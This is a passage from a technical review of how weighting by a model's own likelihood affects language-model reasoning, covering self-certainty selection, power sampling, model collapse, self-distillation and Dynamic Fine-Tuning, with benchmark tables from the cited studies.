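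The coefficient follows a single chain over time, so it makes none of the three comparisons. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues also used entropy to tell right chains from wrong ones, and in models with high coefficients it did so well before the answer appeared. Because each question had only one chain, this test compares chains across questions.

### Picking an answer by self-certainty

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) introduced self-certainty in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* as a rule for choosing among sampled answers, and they and two colleagues later used it as a reward. At each step, self-certainty is the average of −log(V × p) over all V tokens in the vocabulary, where p is a token's probability. An answer's score is the mean over its steps, and it is high when the predictions are sharply peaked, whichever tokens the model then draws.

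The rule is to sample N answers and keep the one with the highest score, so the test compares answers with each other. The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH and on LiveBench-Math, a set of problems released after the model.

| Rule | LiveBench-Math, N = 8 | LiveBench-Math, N = 32 | MATH, N = 8 | MATH, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First readable answer | 17.66 | 17.66 | 49.08 | 49.09 |
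| Lowest perplexity | 20.44 | 18.32 | 53.34 | 51.96 |
| Highest self-certainty | 20.87 | 22.01 | 54.63 | 56.70 |
| Majority vote | 22.50 | 26.25 | 58.60 | 63.40 |
| Votes weighted by self-certainty rank | 23.21 | 26.69 | 58.86 | 64.10 |

Choosing an answer by either confidence score beats taking the first one, so more likely answers to a question tend to be right more often. But a plain vote, which counts how often each final answer appears and ignores token probabilities, does much better.

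The last row uses Borda voting, which combines self-certainty with majority voting. Of N responses, the one ranked r by self-certainty casts (N − r + 1)^p votes for its answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives six responses to a question about the price of 16 glasses. The most certain response gives 12.5, the next two give 64, and the last three give 50. Self-certainty alone picks 12.5 and a majority vote picks 50. With p = 1, Borda voting gives 6 votes to 12.5, 9 to 64 and 6 to 50, so it picks 64, which is correct. On the benchmarks, the gain over plain voting is less than a percentage point and depends on p, which is 1.2 in the table. At p = 2, accuracy on MATH with 64 samples drops to 60.02 percent, below that of plain voting.

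Confidence is more useful where voting is impossible, as with programs, because two correct programs rarely match word for word. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, choosing the program with the highest self-certainty out of 64 raised Llama's accuracy from 18.14 to 21.90 percent.

Kang and colleagues also plot the scores of all right and wrong answers to MATH questions of one difficulty level, and self-certainty separates the two groups better than perplexity does. But the plot pools answers to different questions, and average self-certainty falls as questions get harder, so part of the separation may come from easier questions having both higher scores and more right answers.

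### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to draw answers from the distribution proportional to p^α with α = 4, which they call the power distribution, rather than choose among finished answers. One fully fitted round of training with weights p³ would produce the same distribution, but their method leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

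Lowering the sampling temperature differs from sampling from the power distribution because it sharpens each next-token choice separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, the power distribution gives the openings weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the first gets more weight. Low temperature squares the openings' total probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, so the second gets more weight. Karan and Du consider the power distribution's weighting an advantage, since it steers sampling away from openings that look promising but lead only to improbable text. The same weighting also puts a correct approach at a disadvantage if it has many possible wordings.

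Sampling from this distribution directly is impossible in practice because it would require adding up p^α over every possible text. Karan and Du's procedure instead writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favors higher likelihood. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. On MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the procedure uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

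| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO training on MATH | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gains on MATH500. Still, the gains are large for a procedure that never checks an answer. Power sampling also had a higher pass@k on MATH500 than GRPO for every k above 1, and a higher one than ordinary sampling until the two converged at high k.

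Several groups then reduced the computation the procedure needs. *Power-SMC* (2026) advances many candidate texts in parallel, runs 7 to 40 times faster and reports the same pass@k curves. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, concentrate the rewriting on high-entropy steps and reach 75.8 percent on MATH500 with the same Qwen model. Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, compare several samplers, but their table is not an independent replication. For both Qwen models, its figures for ordinary sampling, low temperature, power sampling and GRPO match Karan and Du's to three decimals on all three shared benchmarks, even though the paper describes its GRPO models as newly trained.

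These procedures probably do not reach their target distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, ran Power-SMC with 64 candidates and found that the final set shared only six distinct beginnings. They also tested a simpler method that kept the four likeliest of 16 partial answers every 64 tokens. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0 percent on MATH500, against 70.6 for Power-SMC and 63.1 for low temperature. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from searching for likely text. Choosing among finished answers by average log-likelihood per token gave 67.2 percent, while choosing by total log-likelihood gave 62.6, no better than low temperature alone.

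To test the true power distribution, Talwar and colleagues trained models to match it closely. The base Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers, as expected when the target is based on raw likelihood. The instruction-tuned version reached 78.4 percent on MATH500, three points above low-temperature sampling. Its pass@k fell as α rose, although mild sharpening (α = 1.5) raised pass@k at large k above the original model's. The strong pass@k that Karan and Du observed may therefore be partly due to their sampler not fully reaching its target distribution.

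Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied Karan and Du's power sampling to newer base models and harder problems. On MATH-500, it beat sampling at temperature 0.6 by 2.35 to 3.50 points. With eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 problems with power sampling and 408 with standard sampling. Ten problems were solved only with standard sampling, and two only with power sampling. On the AIME, a much harder competition, power sampling gave no consistent gain over greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. It also raised the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7 to 13.1 percent.

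In a further experiment in that study, the researchers let Qwen3-4B-Base write its own solutions but inserted its RL-trained version's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4 percent of tokens and raised pass@1 on AIME from 10.0 to 18.4 percent. When they kept the trained model's opening word but used the base model's first choice at the later points of disagreement, pass@1 was only 14.7 percent. These results indicate that, on these problems, the base model ranked some of the most valuable steps below its first choice.

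### Confident errors and the likelihood trap

Selecting answers by confidence can reduce accuracy when the rule gives confidence too much weight. Kang and colleagues also tried averaging self-certainty over all samples that gave the same final answer, then choosing the answer with the highest average. On MATH, accuracy was 46.92 percent with 8 samples and 32.94 percent with 64, compared with 49 percent for taking the first answer. A common answer has an average near the middle of the range, while a rare answer's average may come from a single extreme score. Drawing more samples therefore creates more chances for a wrong answer with one very high score to be chosen.

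More careful rules bring a modest benefit. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) tests a voting scheme in which sampled answers can delegate their votes according to confidence. On 8,099 nontrivial questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the scheme was right and the majority wrong 366 times, and the reverse was true 185 times. Following confidence was therefore a mistake in about a third of the cases where exactly one of the two was right.

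Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, drew eight answers per problem from each of three models and weighted each answer's vote by p³, where p is its likelihood. This corresponds to α = 4. An answer whose log-likelihood is higher by 5 then gets about 3.3 million times the weight, so a single answer usually decides the result. Accuracy was lower than with equal votes in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The worst case was Nemotron-4B on LiveAoPSBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, where accuracy fell from 34.1 to 15.7 percent, below the 21.5 percent for a single sample. For the other two models, the weighted vote still beat a single sample on every benchmark, so their likelier answers were better than average but less reliable than a consensus.

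A fixed exponent also affects some questions far more than others. Yang and colleagues show that for mild sharpening, the KL divergence from the original distribution is about (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of the answers' log-likelihoods. When the answers to a question differ widely in likelihood, an exponent that has little effect on other questions can put almost all the weight on one answer. When the researchers replaced likelihood with an answer's rank among the eight answers and capped the advantage of the top ranks, Nemotron's loss shrank from 18.5 points to 1.0.

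Before models wrote out long reasoning, researchers had already observed that the single most probable text is often poor. Machine translation systems usually looked for probable outputs with beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most likely. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search instead and found that the most probable translation was empty for more than half of their test sentences. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Hugh Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) described a "likelihood trap", in which quality at first improves as text becomes more probable, then falls sharply.

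Kang and colleagues' perplexity results follow this pattern. A larger pool contains more samples with extreme perplexity, and on MATH the lowest-perplexity answer was right less often with 64 samples than with 8. They also found that selecting for low perplexity favored responses with no answer, which were often repetitive or stopped early.

### Routes to one correct answer

Pass@k depends only on the total probability of a correct answer, so the pass@k curves for power sampling show whether the model can still solve problems but not whether it still produces unusual solutions.

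Yang and colleagues come closest to making the comparison across routes. In one representative setting, sharpening raised the typical probability of a correct answer from 0.433 to 0.464. But the correct answer's typical lead over the most probable wrong answer fell from +0.132 to −0.072, because the wrong answer's probability rose even more. This is the situation in which many moderately probable routes lead to the correct answer and one highly probable route leads to a wrong one.

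They then looked only at the correct answers to each problem and found that sharpening concentrated weight on a narrower band of them, those to which the model already assigned the highest probability. A weight of p³ must favor likelier answers, but the formula alone doesn't determine the size of the shift. If all correct answers to a problem had about the same likelihood, sharpening would have left their proportions nearly unchanged. In these models, the likelihoods differed enough that correct answers with moderate or low likelihood lost weight.

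However, those answers need not contain unusual reasoning. Two correct solutions can differ in total likelihood because one is longer or has odder wording, even if both use the same method. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the narrowing alone does not show that the kinds of response changed. To find out, researchers would need to sort correct answers to the same question by method and compare likelihoods between methods, using answers of roughly equal length.

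## Repeated training on a model's own output

A model that trains on a finite sample of its own text can lose rare outputs even when nobody gives extra weight to likely ones, because some rare outputs will be missing from the sample by chance. That loss is the baseline for judging how much harm likelihood weighting adds.

### Random loss and directed loss

Suppose a model produces a particular output with probability 0.01, and its successor is trained on 100 of its samples. The probability that the output appears in none of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If that happens, a successor that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data gives the output probability zero, so the output cannot appear in later samples either.

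Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, take this argument to its limit. If each generation trains only on samples from the one before, a single output eventually has all the probability. The chance that a particular output survives equals its original probability, so the output above disappears in 99 percent of runs and takes over in 1 percent. Shumailov and colleagues call this degeneration model collapse. Models lose rare content in the early stage, and by the late stage their output has little in common with the original data.

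Random loss can be slow when each generation trains on many samples. If a model is trained on M samples from the previous model, two of its outputs are in effect two random picks from those samples. They are the same sample with probability 1/M, and otherwise they are as likely to differ as two outputs from the previous model. The chance that two outputs differ shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/M per generation. It halves in 69 generations when M is 100, and in about 6,900 when M is 10,000.

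Weighting answers by their likelihood removes the less likely ones, and larger samples do not slow the loss. Suppose two correct routes have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If each answer's weight equals its probability, the odds against the second route rise from 4 to 16, then 256, then 65,536 in successive rounds, even with unlimited samples. If the loss were random, the second route would win in one run out of five, and its average probability over many runs would stay at 0.2. With weighting, it loses every time, apart from sampling accidents. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) similarly concludes that bias in the fitting step speeds up collapse in recursive training generally.

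Real networks lose routes less easily than this arithmetic implies. They never give a token a probability of exactly zero, and a route missing from the samples for one question can survive because it appears in answers to others.

### Replacing data and accumulating it

To test their argument, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had the model continue every 64-token block with 64 tokens of its own, then trained the next generation on the continuations. When they kept none of the original text, average perplexity on the real test articles rose from about 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colors. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original text, the damage was minor. That version made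 ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference.

The experiment is weak evidence about random loss because the continuations came from five-way beam search, which normally involves no random sampling and built a strong preference for likely text into the loop. Consistent with that preference, later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high likelihood. They also produced some text that the first model would almost never have generated, which Shumailov and colleagues attribute to errors building up over the generations.

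The main reply was that the outcome depends on whether the old data is kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by larger models. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size. Test loss rose with every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but it stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. Part of the advantage comes from having more data, since a growing but purely synthetic dataset also slowed the decline, though it didn't stop it.

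Linear regression, where exact results are possible, shows why it matters whether each round's data replace the earlier data or are added to them. If they replace the earlier data, the squared error after n rounds is n times the error after one round, because every round adds fresh noise. If data accumulate, the noise from round i affects only 1/i of the dataset, so its contribution to the squared error is scaled by 1/i². The sum of 1/i² never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the first-round error if data are replaced and 1.63 times if they accumulate.

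Researchers still disagree about how reassuring this is. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Position* (2025), a paper on the competing meanings of "model collapse", instead stresses that error probably stays bounded when data accumulate, even as the human share of the data shrinks toward zero. These claims are compatible, because a model's error can stop falling and still stay bounded. The two camps use "collapse" for different outcomes.

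A bound on average error does little to protect unusual reasoning. Suppose 1 in 1,000 correct solutions uses an unusual method, and a model's probability for that method falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. Its average log-loss over whole solutions rises by only about 0.0014, too little to notice on a test-loss curve. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something like this in a separate experiment with generated faces. Accumulating data preserved the major variation, such as apparent gender, but the later models no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories.

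Those faces show that rare features can vanish while overall quality holds up. But neither the faces nor the Wikipedia and TinyStories experiments show how fast a language model would lose a method of proof. Their measures don't capture whether an argument is valid, or whether two texts reach the same conclusion by different reasoning.

### Sampling settings as hidden weights

Most generated training data comes from a model whose sampling settings were chosen for reasons other than likelihood weighting. Sampling at temperature T raises each next-token probability p to the power 1/T and renormalizes. Relative to sampling at T = 1, this gives each token a weight proportional to p^(1/T − 1). At T = 0.5 the weight is p, so training on these samples has the same target as sampling at T = 1 and weighting each token by its probability. At T = 2 the weight is 1/√p, which favors improbable tokens.

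Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. Both give every discarded token a weight of zero. If four continuations have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, top-p sampling at 0.8 keeps the first two and rescales them to 0.625 and 0.375. A second round changes nothing, because both are still needed to reach 0.8. A temperature below 1, however, sharpens the distribution further in every round. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, warn that low temperatures and tight top-k or top-p settings remove rare events from the next training set and weaken rare skills early.

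How much a hidden weight matters depends on what happens to the original data. The table shows what happens to the 0.2 route from the earlier example. It assumes that one token determines the route, every generation samples at temperature 0.5, and each new model fits its data exactly.

| Generation | New data replace old | Data accumulate | Half of each dataset is original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
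| 2 | 0.059 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.093 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.00002 | 0.073 | 0.108 |
| 10 | 0 (rounded) | 0.031 | 0.107 |

Accumulating data slows the directed loss but does not end it, because the original data become an ever smaller share of the total. Keeping that share fixed limits the loss. For example, if half of every dataset is original, the route cannot fall below half its starting frequency.

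In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' language experiments, test loss rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0 when new data replaced old. When data accumulated instead, test loss did not rise at either temperature, which is better than this calculation would suggest. The later models in those runs also trained for more steps, which may have made up for the narrower text.

Favoring more surprising text, the opposite of self-likelihood weighting, seems to help. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) tracked next-token probabilities through repeated fine-tuning on generated text. In the Wikipedia runs, more than half of the top-ranked tokens had a probability above 0.9 by the fifth round. Filtering the training text by perplexity to favor more surprising items led to less collapse than the other strategies compared.

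### Checked samples and raw samples

The obvious safeguard is to check generated answers before training on them. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model writes several solutions to each problem, checks them itself, and is then fine-tuned on the ones that pass.

A perfect check removes errors without changing the proportions among correct routes, though some correct answers can still be lost by chance. A check that rejects correct work more often when it is unfamiliar also causes a systematic loss of unusual routes. If it passes 90 percent of correct solutions that use the usual route and 60 percent of those that use an unusual one, each round multiplies the unusual route's odds by two thirds. After five rounds, those odds are about 13 percent of their starting value.

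A model can also improve by training on its own answers without any check that they are correct. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, then fine-tuned each model on the rest of its own solutions, right or wrong. The table gives the sampling temperature for the training data and the results in percent on LiveCodeBench v6, a test with 131 problems.

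| Model | Training temperature | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@5 before | Pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 42.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 34.0 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 66.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | 69.1 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 54.5 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 12.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 24.0 |

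The zero-gradient argument shows that exact sampling would have produced no expected change, so the training signal must come from the sampling settings. Five of the six models were sampled at a temperature above 1, and all but GPT-OSS had top-k and top-p limits. Suppose three sensible continuations have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and poor ones share the remaining 0.1. Sampling only from the top three at temperature 1.6 gives 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26. The cutoff removes the unlikely continuations, as likelihood weighting tends to do, but the high temperature has the opposite effect on those that remain, and the least likely of the three gains the most.

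Zhang and colleagues argue that code needs both effects. At some points only one token is correct, and sampling from the tail causes errors. At others, such as the choice between a loop and a recursive call, several continuations can lead to working programs. Lowering the temperature during use reduces errors at the first kind of point but also suppresses useful alternatives at the second. In their comparison, the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored no higher than 43.5 percent at any temperature they tried.

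The results suggest that training temperature affects variety. The two models with the highest training temperature had by far the largest gains in pass@5. Llama, the only model trained at a temperature below 1, gained 3.5 points in pass@1 but only 1.0 in pass@5. This comparison is inconclusive because the six models differ in many other ways, and nobody counted how many different algorithms they used.

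In a stress test, Zhang and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at temperature 2.0 with no top-k or top-p limit. About 62 percent of the outputs contained no usable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish. Training on them still raised pass@1 to 48.1 percent and pass@5 to 64.0 percent. The gain therefore doesn't depend on correct examples, but it isn't fully explained. According to their formula, a model that fitted this data perfectly would behave like the original at twice the temperature, yet the original didn't come close to 48.1 percent at any temperature they tried.

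On tests outside competitive programming, the 30-billion-parameter models scored about the same as before, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3 to 55.0 percent on the 2024 AIME. Llama fell from 4.7 to 0.3 percent, often because it answered mathematics questions with a block of code.

### Learning from a better-informed copy

Other methods give the model extra information while it grades its own work. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of research up to August 2026, describes the standard version, on-policy self-distillation. A model first answers a problem as the student. The same model, now the teacher, is given a reference solution in its prompt and computes next-token probabilities at every position in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, so the student gets feedback on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement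 learning gives one reward for the whole answer.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, study a variant in which the demonstration, the solution shown to the teacher, can be one of the student's own correct answers. They derive the best possible student for a fixed teacher. This student's probabilities are found by multiplying each answer's starting probability by a factor and then rescaling. To get the factor, they take the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability with the demonstration in the prompt and its probability without it, average this over the demonstrations, divide by 1 + b, where b is the strength of a KL penalty, and exponentiate.

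This rule favors likely answers indirectly, because they supply most of the demonstrations and a demonstration mainly helps answers that resemble it. Suppose two correct routes have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the demonstrations come in the same proportions. If a demonstration of the first route moves the teacher's probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, and a demonstration of the second moves them to 0.6 and 0.4, the best student gives the second route a probability of 0.14 without a KL penalty and 0.17 with b = 1. A reward for correctness alone would, in the ideal case, leave it at 0.2.

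Their clearest experiment uses a puzzle in which the paths are easy to count. Qwen3-1.7B had to find paths through a graph from a start point to a target, and each valid path ran through a different category of words, such as birds or fruits. Some valid paths in the training puzzles were shorter and therefore easier. The self-distilled model explored fewer categories than a model trained with GRPO. It did well on ordinary puzzles but failed on puzzles where the researchers had removed some of the paths, because it had lost alternative correct paths.

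Varied demonstrations did not solve the problem. In the two-route example, showing the teacher both routes equally often would raise the second slightly, to 0.21. But when Nicolicioiu and colleagues used correct demonstrations from outside the student, the trained models explored few categories at every level of variety tested, so the formula can't be the whole explanation. The result also suggests that diverse demonstrations, which Robert and Qader recommend, are not enough on their own.

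On multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO averaged 71.9 percent on pass@1 and 83.6 percent on pass@16. With self-distillation using three demonstrations per question, it averaged 73.4 percent on pass@1 and 78.5 percent on pass@16. The review describes this as pass@1 rising and pass@16 falling, but the figures compare two separately trained models. The self-distilled model had higher token entropy but solved fewer questions in 16 attempts, which confirms that token entropy is a poor guide to whether a model can find different solutions. Pass@16 is also a flawed measure here, because a model that varies its guesses among a few options will eventually pick the right one.

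Self-distillation can also remove words such as "wait" and "maybe", which reasoning models often use to express doubt or change direction. A teacher that has seen the solution rarely needs these words, so it gives them lower probabilities. Robert and Qader summarize work by Kim and colleagues in which students stopped expressing uncertainty and did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Their review also covers experiments by Kaur and colleagues, in which giving the teacher extra information cut the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17 percent in relative terms, while the same information helped ordinary instruction-tuned models. Self-likelihood weighting would tend to preserve expressions of doubt, because they are common in a reasoning model's own output, so this harm has a different source.

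The kind of extra information matters. Robert and Qader report one comparison in which a critique that copied the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones beat the full reference solution by 5.27 points. Such a critique leaves an unusual approach in place wherever it works, whereas a reference solution changes the teacher's probabilities at every token, including tokens in steps that were already right.

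How the procedure changes the balance among sensible continuations is a better predictor of whether training helps or harms than whether the training text is correct. Training on mostly unusable programs raised pass@5, while training on correct demonstrations led to low pass@16. High-temperature sampling evens out the probabilities of sensible continuations, whereas training on a demonstration favors those that resemble it. The number of rounds also matters. Zhang and colleagues generated their data once, from a frozen model. If their recipe were repeated at temperature 1.6 and each model fitted its data exactly, all the retained tokens would keep moving toward equal probability, including any bad ones that survived the cutoff.

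## Experiments that weight the loss by token probability

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) weights the loss on each reference token by the model's probability p for that token. It is the most literal form of self-likelihood weighting that researchers have tested widely. Implementing it means changing one line of code, so that the loss is −p log p instead of −log p, with the multiplier p treated as a constant when computing the gradient.

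### The argument for the loss

Wu and colleagues justify the multiplier by rewriting ordinary fine-tuning as reinforcement learning. Suppose the model samples an answer and gets a reward of 1/p if the answer exactly matches the reference, and zero otherwise. A match has probability p, so the average update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. An improbable reference answer therefore gets a very large reward, which Wu and colleagues blame for unstable training and poor generalization. Multiplying the loss by p gives every reference answer a reward of 1.

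The rewriting is correct, but ordinary fine-tuning never samples from the model, so those rare, very large rewards never occur. The gradient on a token's logit has size 1 − p. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) notes that it therefore stays below 1 however improbable the token is. The algebra describes what DFT changes, but experiments are needed to tell whether improbable tokens should get less weight.

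### Gains in mathematics

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 problems with worked solutions from the public NuminaMath-CoT collection and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 16 samples per problem.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
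| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

On the harder tests, ordinary fine-tuning sometimes lowered a model's score while DFT raised it. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.88 percent on OlympiadBench before fine-tuning, 12.63 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, and 27.08 percent after DFT. The same happened in programming, where Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's HumanEval score went from 62.2 percent to 54.9 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and to 67.7 percent with DFT.

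The sampling temperature probably accounts for a good part of the mathematics gains. Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0, where a model that leaves some probability on poor tokens will regularly draw them. DFT sharpens the distribution, so it has much the same effect as turning the temperature down. Karan and Du got 69.0 percent on MATH500 from an untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at low temperature, and DFT brought the same model to 68.20 at temperature 1.0. (The two setups differ, since the untrained model scored 49.6 percent in one and 40.12 in the other under ordinary sampling.)

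A later comparison by Hu and colleagues is consistent with this. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same five benchmarks at temperature 0.7 with top-p sampling, and found averages of 33.72 percent untrained, 33.86 after ordinary fine-tuning and 35.93 with DFT. DFT's lead over ordinary fine-tuning was about 2 points, compared with 13.5 in the original study. Hu and colleagues trained on only 10,000 examples, but that is unlikely to explain the smaller lead. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) found a lead of 11 points with the same number of examples, using the related model Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 1.0. Hu and colleagues' lower learning rate may explain some of the difference.

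### Training on the model's own checked answers

Most of these experiments used reference text from outside the model, but one by Wu and colleagues used the model's own text. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote four answers to each of 100,000 questions at temperature 1.0, a program checked the final results, and about 140,000 correct answers went into the training set. Ordinary fine-tuning on them raised the benchmark average from 15.92 to 23.97 percent. DFT on the same answers raised it to 35.43 percent, higher than the 32.00 percent reached by GRPO, which sampled and checked new answers throughout training.

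Here the data and the weights come from nearly the same distribution, so the weighting repeatedly favors the correct solutions the model already writes most often. The correctness check removes wrong answers, and the rest of the gain requires no new information about mathematics. That part may again come mostly from a lower temperature, because weighting tokens by p has the same target as sampling the training data at temperature 0.5. The published scores are averages over samples, so they cannot show whether the model still produces rarer correct solutions.

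The weighting works only when it is applied to individual tokens. When Wu and colleagues weighted each solution by its total likelihood, the average was 15.75 percent, slightly below the untrained model. A 300-token solution whose tokens all have probability 0.8 has a likelihood of about 10^−29, so its weighted loss is almost zero. Weighting by the geometric mean of the token probabilities avoids this problem, but the average was still only 17.21 percent, compared with 31.58 percent when each token was weighted separately.

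This matters for unusual reasoning, because an unusual solution consists mostly of ordinary tokens. During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the reference text before it. If a proof begins with an unexpected substitution and then proceeds by routine algebra, DFT gives the substitution almost no weight and trains on the algebra at close to full strength. The model gets better at finishing such a proof once someone has begun it, but hardly becomes more likely to begin one itself.

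### Where the method helps and where it fails

Wu and colleagues found the first clear failure of DFT themselves. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.24 to 36.62 percent, while DFT lowered it to 30.14 percent. A model assigns low probability to the tokens of a fact it has not learned, and DFT gives those tokens less weight.

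In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this observation systematically with 8 base models and 27 benchmarks in 7 domains. They used a family of losses, (1 − p^α)/α, where p is the probability of the reference token and α sets how strongly training favors probable tokens. The pull on the reference token's logit is p^α × (1 − p). As α approaches zero, the loss becomes the ordinary one, and α = 1 gives the same gradient as DFT. With α = 10, the pull is strongest at a probability of about 0.91.

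Their explanation is a "model-capability continuum", which ranks tasks by the model's prior knowledge of them. They measure this by the average probability the model gives to the training set's tokens before training on them. The table shows one model for each of their three main tasks, with scores in percent.

| Task | Average starting probability | Model | Ordinary loss | Probability loss (α = 1) |
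|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.81 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medical questions | about 0.50 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Letter-art puzzles | about 0.01 | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.20 | 0.00 |

In medicine, the average scores for the two losses stayed within 2 points of each other for all four models tested, but the gap was larger on some individual benchmarks. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the probability loss scored almost 13 points higher on one benchmark and 10 points lower on another.

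To solve the puzzles, a model has to read words drawn with keyboard characters, which its pretraining data hardly covered. None of the four models trained with the probability loss got an exact match. This is partly because they learned improbable tokens slowly, as expected from the earlier arithmetic. But slow learning alone would have left Qwen2.5-7B roughly where it began, and the probability loss made it worse. The similarity between its answers and the right ones, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 44.92 to 10.15, while the ordinary loss raised it to 82.48.

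Comparing mathematics with letter art changes many things besides the model's knowledge, so Li and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied only the size of the model. In general instruction tuning, the ordinary loss worked better for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the probability loss worked better for a 14-billion-parameter one. In mathematics, the advantage of the probability loss grew between 3 and 32 billion parameters. These results are better evidence for the continuum than the comparison of the three main tasks.

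The amount of training also matters, but the continuum doesn't account for it. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on medical questions. With 10,000 examples, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 33.37 percent and DFT averaged 29.19, below the model's 31.38 before fine-tuning. With 30,000, ordinary fine-tuning scored 36.02 and DFT 33.14. With 100,000, DFT was ahead, 38.06 to 35.71. DFT would produce this pattern if it only delayed the learning of improbable tokens.

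Li and colleagues suggest that developers choose a loss by measuring average starting probability, but they add that probability is an imperfect sign of ability. A model that is confidently wrong about a subject would score high on this measure, and developers who relied on it would choose the loss that entrenches the model's errors.

### Are improbable tokens noise?

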